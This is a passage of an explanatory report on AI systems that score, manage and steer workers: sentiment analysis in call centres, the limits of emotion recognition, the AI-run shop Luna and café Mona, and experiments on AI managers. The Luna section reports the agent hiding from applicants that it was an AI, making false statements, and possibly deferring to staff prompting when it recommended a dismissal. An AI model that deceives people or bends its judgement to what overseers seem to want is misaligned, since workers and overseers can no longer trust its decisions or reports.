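Patty counts phrases rather than recognizing emotions, so an employee can say "thank you" while furious and get full credit. According to The Jerusalem Post, the company is also training the software to capture conversational tone, to give managers a clearer picture of hospitality across shifts. This would bring it closer to judging how workers sound, and critics doubt that it could take a tense or volatile customer into account. Supporters reply that in restaurants with high turnover and little time for training, an assistant that answers questions immediately makes the job easier. That is a good argument for using Patty to help with recipes, but such help doesn't require counting polite phrases.

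The Jerusalem Post reports a plan to bring Patty to 7,000 North American locations by the end of 2026. However, a spokesperson told Entrepreneur that the web and app platform, called BK Assistant, would reach all US restaurants by then, and described the headset voice separately as a pilot in 500. The larger figure probably refers to the app, and it is unclear whether the headsets have gone beyond the pilot.

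### Scores for every call

Call centres have gone further, and there the scores can affect pay. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers in British call centres. It found that 81.3 per cent of agents in telecoms and finance work under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis, software that rates how positive or negative a conversation is. The share whose sentiment is scored must be somewhat lower, since not all recording includes this analysis.

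They also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres, who said that sentiment-related scores can move variable pay, the part that depends on performance, by up to 40 per cent. If an agent had a salary of £24,000 and a possible bonus of £2,500, for example, the scores would put up to £1,000 a year at stake. That would be enough to make her monitor her tone of voice, though it is much less than 40 per cent of her total pay.

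Some workers have seen their scores drop without explanation since the software was introduced. Managers and outside suppliers typically tell them that it analyses only the technical content of a call. Many union representatives doubt this and suspect that it also scores tone, and that it may mark down some accents and disadvantage neurodivergent colleagues. Pannini and Benassi didn't test the software, so these suspicions are unconfirmed, and union representatives probably hear more from dissatisfied workers than from contented ones. But nobody in these workplaces seems well placed to check, since employees can't see the criteria and many managers have only a limited understanding of how the software produces the scores.

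Employers argue for the software on the grounds that it covers every call, whereas supervisors used to listen to a sample. Covering more calls reduces the effect of chance errors, but not of consistent bias. Suppose that chance errors on a single call are typically 15 points out of 100. Averaged over ten calls, they shrink to about 5 points, and over a thousand calls to about half a point. But if the software also takes 5 points off every call because of an agent's accent, her average after a thousand calls will be very precise and still 5 points too low, and it will look more trustworthy than a supervisor's impression of ten calls.

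The legal services arm of the Co-op, a British retail and services group, uses software built on OpenAI's technology to grade staff calls against more than 50 criteria, according to Tech Times UK's *You Are Being Watched* (2026). *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026) reports that workers there called it "oppressive and dystopian", while managers say it only supports operations. The firm handles wills and probate, so many of its callers have just lost somebody, and sounding kind to them is a large part of the work.

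The software may not be the only reason such workplaces feel bad to work in. In interviews for *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work* (2026), 34 call-centre workers tended to "see through" the technology and attribute their experience of it to how their organisation already treated people. Similarly, Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about sentiment analysis where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. In many workplaces, though, employers consulted staff only after deciding to adopt the software.

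### Can software tell what a worker feels?

Inferring emotion from a face assumes that people who feel the same emotion move their faces in the same way. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviewed the evidence and found a real but weak link. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but on average less than 30 per cent of the time. They also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. How people express an emotion varies between cultures and situations, and even between people in the same situation. So even a camera that detects scowls very accurately can be a poor guide to whether someone is angry.

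Software that reads emotions from faces can also treat racial groups differently. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial systems. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when both smiled equally. Microsoft's system rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, though the gap disappeared as their smiles widened. A Black employee under such a system would have to smile more than a white colleague to get the same score. Microsoft withdrew emotion inference from its face service in 2022. Rhue's results don't describe the systems on sale now, but they show how such a bias could reach a worker's record.

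Emotion is similarly hard to read from voices. The winning system in the 2024 Odyssey challenge, a research contest on natural speech, correctly sorted about 37 per cent of clips into eight emotional categories, compared with about 12 per cent for random guessing. Newer models have probably improved on this. A more basic problem is that "correctly" here means matching the labels listeners chose for each clip. Even a perfect score would show only that the software matches listeners' judgments, and people often misjudge how a stranger on the telephone feels. A supplier's claim of "90 per cent accuracy" may therefore be true without showing that the software can tell a frustrated agent from one with a flat voice.

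Even accurate emotion-detection software produces many false alarms when the emotion is rare. Suppose a call-centre worker takes 1,000 calls a month and is frustrated on 50 of them. The software catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. It flags 40 calls correctly and 95 wrongly, so about 70 per cent of its flags are mistakes. A manager who saw 135 flagged calls on a dashboard could easily conclude that the worker had an attitude problem.

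The case for these systems is stronger when employers use them to assess how workers speak rather than what they feel. Software can count interruptions and long silences, which can help a trainer choose which calls to listen to. Software that rates how a worker would sound to a customer may also be useful, because the employer is paying for how she sounds. The evidence is weakest for claims about a particular worker's feelings, such as that she is afraid of losing her contract, and these claims would matter most for covert emotional steering.

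The EU largely bans emotion recognition at work when it uses biometric data, but the ban doesn't cover text, which gives employers a reason to analyze text instead. An accurate transcript avoids the problem of accents, but it contains even less evidence of what the speaker felt than a recording does.

### How a wrong reading can still steer someone

Workers may change what they show if they expect software to judge their feelings. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, interviewed 15 adult workers in the United States, who regarded such software as a deep violation of their privacy. The interviews suggested that it could enforce the emotional labour employers demand, and that workers might also choose to perform more emotional labour to hide their real feelings from it. Fifteen interviews can't show how common this response is, but it is plausible and would make the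 software's readings even less accurate.

A US survey of 395 people by Corvite and colleagues (2023) found less uniform opinions. About a third saw no benefit to themselves in their employer's use of emotion AI, so most could think of at least one. One possible benefit is that an employer notices when someone is struggling. However, many respondents had not experienced emotion AI at work, and whether a worker welcomes or dreads such attention might depend on whether she trusts her employer.

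The thank-you model from the previous section needs only a small change to show why accuracy matters less than one might think. Let e be the effort an agent puts into sounding warm, and let her score be ke + ε, where k is how strongly the score responds to warmth and ε is random error. She receives a bonus of b for each point, and the effort costs her e²/2. The effort that leaves her best off is

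> e = bk

The error term has dropped out of the formula, and her actual feelings don't appear in it. A very noisy score makes her pay unpredictable, which she may hate, but she has the same reason to sound warmer as long as doing so raises the score on average.

k doesn't have to be the software's true response either, because the agent acts on what she believes k to be. Suppose the managers in Pannini and Benassi's call centres are right that the software analyses only technical content. An agent who suspects that tone counts will still spend her day controlling her tone, even though the software doesn't measure it. Secrecy about the criteria makes this more likely, because she can't find out that tone doesn't count.

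Unlike random error, bias shifts an agent's score in the same direction every time. If an employer pays the bonus only above a score of 80, and the software takes 6 points off for an agent's accent, she has to sound 6 points warmer than her colleagues to earn it. The dashboard then shows her performing the same as they do, although she has done more emotional labour for the same pay.

Workers don't always follow opaque software. Kellogg and colleagues describe a telecommunications company whose salespeople received recommendations from a model but couldn't see the reasons for them. The recommendations often conflicted with the salespeople's own judgement about which customers to pursue, and their commissions were at stake, so they only pretended to comply. The conflict ended when the employer dismissed many of them. Workers can doubt a score fairly safely, but they need some security to refuse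 to act on it.

Software that learns which messages raise output can work even when it misreads workers' emotions. The claims handler's assistant sends message D, the one about being proud of her, when it infers that she fears losing her contract. That inference may only reflect short replies and a slow afternoon. If people who show that pattern tend to close more claims after message D, the software will keep sending it, whatever they are feeling. A test showing that the software can't detect fear would be a good reason to distrust the supplier's marketing, but it wouldn't establish that the messages have no effect on her.

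## What has happened where AI agents manage people?

Since April 2026 an AI agent called Luna has managed Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco. Unlike the claims handler's assistant, Luna has formal power over staff. It hires them, sets their shifts and can recommend dismissing them. The shop belongs to Andon Labs, a start-up that studies AI agents by letting them run real businesses. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the lab leased the premises for three years and gave Luna a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. Luna's task was to open a shop there and run it at a profit. A profit target resembles the instructions that led models in the bookshop experiment to use emotional language, so one might expect Luna to try praise or guilt on its staff.

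Most of what outsiders know about Luna comes from Andon Labs, which gains from the publicity, and from reporters who visited the shop. Luna had hired only three people before August. It may also treat people differently now, because its software has changed. The Next Web names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model behind Luna in August, but a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December, shows the much newer Claude Fable 5.2 on the shop's screen.

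### Job interviews, cameras and a lost rota

Luna advertised the jobs on the recruitment site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. With some applicants, it disclosed that it was an AI only if they asked. Luna said it wouldn't lead with this in a job advert because "it would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

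This is the clearest case at Andon Market of software choosing what to tell people for its effect on what they do. It falls short of covert emotional steering, because confusion and loss of interest needn't involve much feeling, and nothing suggests that Luna tailored the advert to anyone's emotions. But some people would rather not work for software, and the advert left out what they needed to know to avoid it. (A later section covers the duty to disclose an AI under EU law.) Luna's explanation may also be wrong, because a model generates such an explanation when asked, and it can differ from whatever actually produced the advert.

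Luna also watches the shop through security cameras. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, lists employee surveillance among its concerns. The monitoring isn't very accurate. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that Luna repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in photos of the shop floor for a loose coaster and asks the clerk, Felix Carson, to remove it. This mistake is harmless, but Luna could also misjudge whether a clerk is idle.

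The same entry accuses Luna of lying about what it had done in the shop. "Lying" implies an intention to deceive, and some of Luna's other false statements look more like mistakes. For example, a reporter was told to expect a call back, although Luna can't make outgoing calls. Luna blamed the way it had briefed Wren, the voice agent that answers its phone. Whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake makes little difference to the person who relies on it. An agent this unreliable could falsely tell the claims handler that her colleagues will have to cover for her (message C) without intending to make her feel guilty.

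The closest example to message C at Andon Market came the day after the shop opened, when Luna, having lost the staff rota, emailed every employee asking someone to come in. A last-minute plea like this can easily make people feel that they are letting somebody down, but the shortage was real, even though Luna had caused it. The emails would count as emotional steering only if they had been worded or timed to affect the employees' feelings, and no published account suggests that they were.

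Luna has used warm language about its staff. Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*, published in Luna's name 13 days after the shop opened, praised two employees, Felix and Kaia, for creating a "warmth in the space that I can't replicate". The post was a reply to sceptics on an internet forum, so the praise may have had more to do with the shop's reputation than with the employees' effort.

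Even if Luna had tried guilt or praise, the shop's sales figures couldn't have shown whether it worked, because a clerk who worked twice as hard would have sold about as much. When IEEE Spectrum spoke to Carson about an hour into his shift, two customers had come in and neither had bought anything.

### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee under a staff handbook Luna had written. TechFeed reports that the handbook required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal for further lateness. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. At that rate, the third late arrival would come after about four shifts, so a formal warning was due almost at once, but Luna recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. On one of the late shifts, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late.

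Luna had lost track of the handbook. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent that runs for months has to store older material and search for it when it needs it. Luna didn't search for the handbook until someone at Andon Labs told it to.

Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that a member of the lab's staff then prompted Luna to review the handbook, and Luna recommended a formal warning. The staff member told Luna that the employee had already received warnings and, after further prompting, Luna agreed to dismissal. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Luna had advised that the news was best given in a conversation, which meant by a human.

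Lateness was one of several complaints. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that the employee went to buy snacks with the company card after Luna had approved the trip and then forbidden it. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" to prevent the employee from leaving the shop unattended.

The Next Web also reports that Luna had spent months issuing progressive warnings and arranging extra training. That is hard to reconcile with 11 unrecorded late arrivals, or with the fact that Luna's first recommendation was a formal warning its handbook had required months earlier. Most likely, the earlier warnings were informal and Luna had lost track of them too.

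Andon Labs said that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. That may be true in a narrow sense, but software has long influenced who keeps their work. Uber was removing drivers with low ratings from its app a decade earlier. The new element seems to be that a language model read one person's record and recommended what to do about it.

### Was Luna gentler than a human boss?

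Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. In his view, the experiment did not show that an AI would be more ruthless or worse for the employee. The lab called the dismissal "a single event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act", as quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

Petersson is probably right about the timing, but the delay doesn't necessarily mean Luna was lenient. Luna let most of the late arrivals pass because it had lost its own rules, not because it had weighed the employee's circumstances. If Andon Labs gives Luna a better memory, it will stop overlooking lateness for that reason. The delay may not have helped the employee much either, since after months of tolerance they could reasonably have thought that nobody minded. A formal warning after the third late arrival would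 have made the risk clear while there was still time to change.

It is also unclear how much of the decision was Luna's. It first recommended a warning, then moved to dismissal after a human gave it new information and prompted it again. Luna may have applied the handbook to the new facts, or it may have picked up what the lab's staff seemed to want and agreed, as models often do. One dismissal can't show which explanation is right, but Andon Labs could test them by repeatedly giving copies of Luna the same attendance record, varying only whether the human seems to favour keeping the employee. If the recommendation followed the human's apparent preference, that would be evidence of Luna's deference more than of its harshness.

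Petersson doesn't expect the gentleness to last. According to Barmann, he told Inc. that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people might not want to live in a future where such models can fire them.

Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200, and that Petersson blamed Luna's lenient management and poor business sense. Poor business sense seems far more important. The shop had few customers and an odd mixture of stock, and its revenue was well below the cost of running the AI, which a punctual clerk wouldn't have fixed. Still, an owner who believes leniency loses money has a reason to want a stricter agent.

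The employees' opinions vary. One told Pirate Wires that this was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". Carson called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. Ynet reports that workers found reporting to an algorithmic boss "nauseating" and "disgusting", but it doesn't name them or say what they objected to. The first two accounts deserve more weight because the reporters spoke to staff directly, though the staff knew they were talking to the press about their employer's experiment.

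### Who answers for Luna's decisions?

Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Luna's staff are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. When it launched the shop, the lab wrote, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and added, "For now." Petersson has said that the lab would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision.

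This is a real safeguard because employees can take complaints to a company that can overrule Luna. It is a weaker check on the dismissal, because the lab's staff reviewed a recommendation that one of them had elicited from Luna, with no independent review. The safeguard also depends on Andon Labs being an unusual employer that studies how agents fail and expected the shop to lose money. In September the lab began offering Pion, the platform it uses to run its own businesses, to outsiders through a waiting list. A company that uses Pion to cut costs would have less reason to question an agent's decision on an employee's behalf.

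Luna hasn't always been clear about who is in charge. For Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, a reporter asked whom the employees would bargain with if they formed a union. "They'd be bargaining with me," Luna answered, calling itself the owner and operator. It promised to negotiate in good faith and said it wouldn't retaliate, because that would be illegal and wrong. Yet in the same interview it said that Andon Labs owned the shop and that it needed approval from people there for major decisions. An employee who took Luna's first answer literally would bring a pay claim to a manager that might not be able to grant it. The promise itself is mildly encouraging, but it answers a hypothetical question from a journalist and can't show how Luna would treat an actual union. (A later section deals with union rights.)

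After the reporter thanked Luna, but before he hung up, it said "That went well," in what sounded like a note to itself, and added that it had handled the sensitive questions. This may matter more for emotional steering, because it shows that an agent can hold a friendly conversation and also generate a separate assessment of how it dealt with the other person. The remark isn't evidence of manipulation, since a human manager might think the same after an interview. If Luna writes similar notes after talking to employees, those notes would show more about its aims than its messages to them.

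### Messages at night in Stockholm

Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm in much the same way. Euronews reports that an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini model, handles everything from hiring to supplies, while human baristas make the coffee. One barista got his job after a 30-minute interview with Mona. In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, he says the salary is good but the café doesn't respect his right to disconnect from work. Mona messages him at all hours of the night, forgets his holiday requests and regularly asks him to pay for purchases himself.

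These complaints are more serious than anything Carson describes, and none of them requires emotional language. A human manager has to be awake to text staff at three in the morning and would probably know that it was rude, but an agent can send messages at any hour. Luna told Sherwood News that a human owner would need sleep, "but I can just keep going", and gave briefing its team outside opening hours as an example of its efficiency. A developer could largely solve this problem by holding messages until the next shift.

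The requests for money come closer to an emotional appeal. A barista who buys milk for the café is doing his employer a favour, and he may find it awkward to refuse the system that sets his shifts. Mona asks the worker to give first, whereas in the gift-exchange experiments the employer gave something extra and hoped for effort in return. Mona may ask only because it can't get a payment to the shop in time, but that doesn't reduce the pressure on the barista.

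Willison (2026) quotes the lab's account of how Mona, the AI manager, ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers can see Mona's stranger purchases. They are probably not very afraid of a manager they mock in front of customers.

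Lichtenberg reports that, according to Petersson, the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour protection authorities. This counts in the lab's favour, but it doesn't show that the inspectors looked at night-time messages or holiday requests. The lab also said it would have intervened if Mona had offered poor pay. It can judge a salary from one figure in a contract, but it would have to read months of messages to notice that an agent was wearing someone down.

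### Strangers for hire and copies of managers

On RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, AI agents hire people with almost no involvement from an employer. The agents post physical tasks, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building, and people accept them for a fee. Far more people have signed up than have completed work there, so sign-ups overstate how many people the agents direct. With so many people available, an agent can offer a declined task to someone else and has little reason to make anyone feel guilty. Someone who needs the money may accept a bad offer without any emotional appeal.

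Emotional appeals would be more useful to an agent that imitates a worker's own boss. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) studied "manager clone" agents, which learn from a manager's messages and past decisions and then do some of the managing. Across six workshops, 23 managers and workers invented and discussed scenarios about such clones. They imagined a clone attending meetings in the manager's place, passing information along, speeding up routine work and extending the manager's leadership to more people. They also worried about the effects on individuals, working relationships and whole organisations. They wanted designers to put workers' perspectives first and to strengthen the bonds between people at work. These were predictions, and 23 people can't represent workers in general.

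Their concern for working relationships seems well founded. The claims handler can dismiss "I'm proud of you" as software when her assistant says it, but a clone of her team leader, using the team leader's usual phrases, draws on a relationship she already values. The team leader might in fact be proud of her, but may not know that the clone sent the message, and the handler could find out only by asking.

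The interviews in *From Tool to Agent* are better evidence of how workers respond because they covered AI that people already work with. If everyone presumes that an AI manager is correct, as workers in that study reported, workers comply by default, without any threat or plea. Only those who object have to justify themselves, and they must show that the system is wrong, often without knowing how it reached its answer and with fewer human colleagues to ask.

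At Andon Market the presumption seems to be reversed. Carson sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back room because that would leave the sales floor unattended. "It's almost like I'm running the store," he told IEEE Spectrum. He can see the electrical cover that Luna misidentifies as a coaster, and he has a human employer's backing. The claims handler is much more likely to do as her assistant says, because she can't see how it reached its figures and her contract is about to expire.

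## Do people work differently when an AI praises, judges or pays them?

Felix Carson sometimes ignores Luna's requests, but nobody knows whether he would also ignore a human manager's. Experiments can answer questions like this by randomly assigning people an AI or a human manager. For the claims handler, the most useful experiment would use only an AI and compare how much work people did after it praised them, made them feel guilty or did neither. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The existing ones mostly compare an AI with a human as the source of ratings, pay or help, and their results appear to conflict.

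### A pay gap in Minecraft

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) set up a workplace in the video game Minecraft. The 382 workers, all experienced players, had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated them as beginner (paid nothing), intermediate (20 cents) or advanced (50 cents).

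The researchers randomly assigned each worker one of four managers: a skilled human player, a human who saw an AI's recommendation before deciding, a rule-based AI, or an AI that had learned from crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos. The rule-based AI rated workers by how quickly they got through the steps towards a pickaxe. Both AIs actually rated the workers, whereas many earlier experiments only pretended to use an AI.

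| Who gave the rating | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29¢ |
| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26¢ |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18¢ |
| Video-trained AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11¢ |
| Workers, rating themselves beforehand | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28¢ (if managers had agreed) |

The rule-based AI paid about 40 per cent less than the human managers, yet its workers rated their evaluations just as fair and reported no detectable loss of motivation. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a "muted emotional response". Under a human manager, workers who got the rating they expected found it much fairer than workers who got a lower one. That gap was less than half as large under the rule-based AI. Workers who felt fairly treated were more motivated in the next round, so a weaker reaction to disappointing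 ratings would have kept motivation up. The researchers inferred the muted emotion from answers about fairness and did not ask workers about anger or hurt.

The result is striking, but "a 40 per cent wage cut" makes it sound larger than it was. The figure compares two groups of workers who couldn't see each other's pay, and no worker saw their own pay fall by that much. The rule-based AI paid less mainly because it hardly ever rated workers above their own estimate. It wasn't detectably more likely than the humans to rate them below it, and a worker who thought she was intermediate and was rated "intermediate" had little reason to feel cheated. The sums were also small. Including the $7.80 everyone received for taking part, a typical worker earned about $8.67 under a human and $8.34 under the rule-based AI, a difference of 4 per cent.

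The video-trained AI cut pay by 60 per cent, and its workers felt less fairly treated and less motivated, even though they saw the same robot avatar and label as the rule-based AI's workers. This counts against the simplest explanation, that people don't mind what software does to them. Perhaps the ratings were too harsh to accept, or perhaps they made less sense. The difference between the two AIs is also less clear than it looks, because the margin of error for the rule-based AI includes a drop in motivation as big as the one under the video-trained AI.

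Dong and colleagues switched off messages between managers and workers, so their experiment provides some evidence of how people react to a low rating from software, but not of how they would react to being told "I'm proud of you".

### Volunteers who expected an AI judge

A larger experiment found that people worked less for an AI evaluator, at least when they didn't much care about the work. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 1,491 American volunteers to write a message encouraging donations to a food bank. They told some that a group of people would evaluate the message and others that an AI would. They also offered some volunteers a bonus for good ratings, and secretly timed everyone's writing.

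Volunteers spent about five minutes writing on average. Expecting an AI judge cut that time by 36 seconds without a bonus and 40 seconds with one, or roughly 11 to 14 per cent, among the less committed volunteers, who gave food shortages a lower priority than the typical volunteer did. It had no detectable effect on the more committed. The finding depends on splitting the volunteers by commitment, because the reductions in the whole sample were smaller and could be due to chance. Abel and colleagues had registered that split in advance, which makes the finding much more credible. The less committed also spent 16 per cent less time writing optional hashtags when they were unpaid and an AI was the judge.

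The bonus made people write for longer under either judge but didn't close the gap between the two. Volunteers who used AI several times a week had a higher opinion of its judgement but didn't respond any better to being evaluated by it. Making the AI sound more human didn't help either. One group learned that the AI would assess how "sympathetic, emotionally impactful, and relatable" their message was. They believed this, and many more of them expected emotional language to score well, but they didn't rate the process any better or write for any longer.

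The drop may be partly due to people doubting that the AI could recognise good writing. As with the call-centre scores, someone who thinks her effort barely affects her rating has little reason to try. When Abel and colleagues adjusted for how effective volunteers thought the evaluator was, the drop among the less committed shrank by about a quarter, from 41 seconds to 31. The rest may come from a dislike of having software judge one's good deeds, or from something the study's questions missed.

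An employer might hardly notice the difference. An extra 162 seconds of writing went with quality only 0.08 standard deviations higher, so 40 seconds would correspond to about 0.02. But when the less committed volunteers were unpaid and expected an AI judge, human raters scored their messages 3.5 points lower out of 100. The raters found no such drop when these volunteers were paid.

The type of task probably explains much of the difference from the Minecraft experiment. Software can clearly measure whether somebody has made a pickaxe, and how fast, but predicting whether a message would move a stranger to give money takes judgement, which people doubt software has. If that's right, the claims handler would accept her assistant's count of closed claims more readily than its assessment of a condolence letter.

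AI managers may also lead people to do less unassigned work, such as helping colleagues. Abel and colleagues cite Granulo and colleagues (2024), who found that workers under algorithmic management gave other workers about a fifth less advice, even though their own work was no worse. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which people read identical public health slogans and were 13 per cent less likely to contribute one of their own when a label credited the slogans to an AI. They weren't working for or with the AI, so this is at most weak evidence about AI managers.

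### The same kind words, with an AI label

People rate the same supportive words as less empathetic when they think an AI wrote them, an effect called the empathy penalty. In the largest test of this effect, Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,282 people. An AI wrote all the responses, but participants found them more supportive when they were labeled as human. The penalty applied mainly to responses that expressed shared feeling and care, such as the assistant's "I'm proud of you", rather than a tally of closed claims.

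Kind words from an AI can still have value despite the penalty. The title of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* states its main result. Models write sympathetic messages well enough to outscore humans even after the penalty, but people may want more from sympathy than good wording. Participants thought that more effort had gone into the AI's messages than into the humans'. For both sources, messages that seemed to take more effort also seemed more empathetic, but the link was about a fifth weaker for the AI. Gift exchange would predict a much bigger difference.

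Workers make a similar distinction about managers. In research summarised by HKUST, Mingyu Li and T. Bradford Bitterly surveyed delivery riders. Riders managed entirely by AI trusted their managers less, and rated them as less kind, warm and caring, than riders with a mix of human and AI management did. Riders hadn't been assigned to their managers at random, so Li and Bitterly followed up with experiments. In these, which they describe in *AI managers may be efficient. Do workers trust them?* (2025), participants imagined a job with the same pay and monitoring under either an AI or a human regional manager. They trusted the AI much less even when it made identical decisions.

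The gap mattered most when people needed compassion. Participants who imagined a traffic accident wanted to get away from AI management, and they minded asking an AI for bereavement leave more than for a holiday. These findings concern trust in an imagined boss, though, and workers may well obey a boss they distrust.

Kind messages from software can still change how people feel. UCLA Anderson Review reports an experiment by Hanqiu Li and Margaret Shih with more than 1,200 participants, in which people were less angry after talking to a chatbot that acknowledged their feelings than to one that didn't. This comes close to varying an AI's warmth at work, but the experiment measured anger, not effort. It also suggests that an employer could use simulated rapport to calm people down after a bad rating, not just to make them work harder.

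### Working beside an AI

An AI co-worker has no power to rate or pay people, so their behaviour towards it shows more clearly whether they treat it as somebody to get on with. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) had 2,310 people make adverts for a think tank, and analysed the results for 2,234 of them. For 40 minutes, each person shared a workspace and a chat window with either another participant or an AI agent that could write and edit text and choose pictures, without being told which they had.

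People with an AI partner produced 50 per cent more adverts per worker than people with a human partner. Human partners apologised for getting coffee and told each other not to worry, while people with an AI mostly gave instructions. Ju and Aral report 18 per cent fewer social and emotional messages with an AI, but this is a fall in the share of such messages, from about 58 to 47 per cent. People with an AI sent 62 per cent more messages overall, so on those averages they each sent about 16 social or emotional messages, compared with about 12 for people with a human partner. The share fell because they also sent many more instructions.

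Ju and Aral found that in human pairs, people whose messages were more social submitted more adverts. With an AI partner that link disappeared, and the more sociable people's adverts were rated somewhat worse. Nobody was assigned to be sociable, so the people who chatted to the AI may have been less interested in the task.

Employees at Procter & Gamble seem to have enjoyed working with AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment in which 791 of the company's professionals spent a day on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with people who worked alone without AI, those who worked alone with it reported a rise in positive emotions, such as enthusiasm and energy, that was 0.46 standard deviations larger. Their negative emotions, such as anxiety and frustration, fell by 0.23 standard deviations more. People who had a human partner but no AI reported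 a rise in positive emotions about 0.27 standard deviations larger than those who worked alone without AI.

These are large effects on real employees, but the AI was a work aid that helped them produce better proposals. They may have felt good because the day went well, so the result doesn't show that they would enjoy an AI boss. People with AI also picked the best of their own five ideas less often, about 37 per cent of the time compared with about half the time for human pairs without AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that AI's tendency to affirm whatever people propose may have weakened their judgement. If so, praise meant to encourage the claims handler could make her worse at spotting her own mistakes.

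### The experiment nobody has run

A few experiments come close to testing an AI manager's emotional appeals. In *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) varied the AI partner's personality by prompting agents to show different levels of five standard traits, including agreeableness. The participants were apparently the same 1,258 people who worked with an AI in the advert task. As the title suggests, the right personality depends on the person. However, working with an agreeable AI co-worker is quite different from having an AI manager say it is disappointed.

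Researchers at Kyoto University had 109 Japanese gig workers talk to a chatbot about their work in two sessions a week apart, according to ISRCTN's *AI Feedback and workplace social support* (2026), an entry in a register of trials. They instructed the chatbot to give half the workers only praise and the other half only criticism. They then asked the workers how supported they felt, not how much they worked. The entry gives no results.

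Margalit and Raviv (2024) studied performance and found, as Abel and colleagues report, that positive feedback from an AI manager motivated people less than positive feedback from a human. An anonymous AsPredicted plan, *The Effect of Algorithmic Management on Work Performance* (2023), seems to belong to this research. If it does, the "positive feedback" may have been a favourable decision rather than praise. In the plan, the good experience is that an algorithm or a member of the HR team assigns someone to a better-paid, higher-status task.

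*Just Words?* reports that workers who heard a charismatic speech from a human raised their output by about 17 per cent. This is a good benchmark for the missing experiment, which would test an AI manager in the same way. The experiment should be quite easy to run, and Becker, de Jong and colleagues already recommend purpose-built chatbots to leadership researchers in *Using customized, conversational AI agents in leadership and management research*.

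But such a test would need to be large. Writing time in Abel and colleagues' experiment typically varied by 162 seconds from person to person. With that much variation, a test with about 170 people in each group could detect a 17 per cent effect. Detecting a 5 per cent effect, about the size of the effect thank-you cards had when everyone got one, would take more than 1,900 people in each group. A small experiment that finds no effect of AI praise will therefore prove very little. An employer with thousands of staff could learn the answer long before any university does.

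### Why discount both kindness and unfairness?

It seems contradictory that people should be cold towards an AI's kindness and also forgiving of its low ratings. But both could come from the belief that nobody meant anything by it. The earlier thank-you model, in which effort was β + γa, needs only one more term to show this. Let a, which stood for recognition, be negative when a manager treats a worker unfairly. Now add φ, a number between 0 and 1 for how far she thinks someone meant it:

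> e = β + φγa

With a human manager φ is near 1. Suppose it is 0.5 for software. If a team leader's praise adds four claims a day to a worker's output and an unfair rating removes four, the same treatment from the assistant adds or removes two. An insurer that knew this would have the team leader give the praise and the software give the low ratings. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023) give sellers much the same advice in the title of their paper, "Bad News? Send an AI. Good News? Send a Human".

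The model implies that an employer gains fairly little from an AI's simulated rapport and more from its apparent impartiality. Dong and colleagues worry about this, and call it "silent exploitation". Workers' anger has traditionally put some limit on how badly an employer can treat them, and software may weaken that limit even if it sends no emotional messages.

But one result doesn't fit the model, which predicts a weaker reaction to AI ratings than to human ones. A week after the food bank task, Abel and colleagues told volunteers whether their message had scored above or below the median, and asked them to write a slogan without pay. Among those who had done the first task without a bonus, people criticised on the basis of AI ratings spent about 13 seconds (nearly 20 per cent) less on the slogan than people criticised on the basis of human ratings. The difference could well be due to chance.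 If it's real, it may be because people see little point in trying harder to please a judge they think is incompetent.

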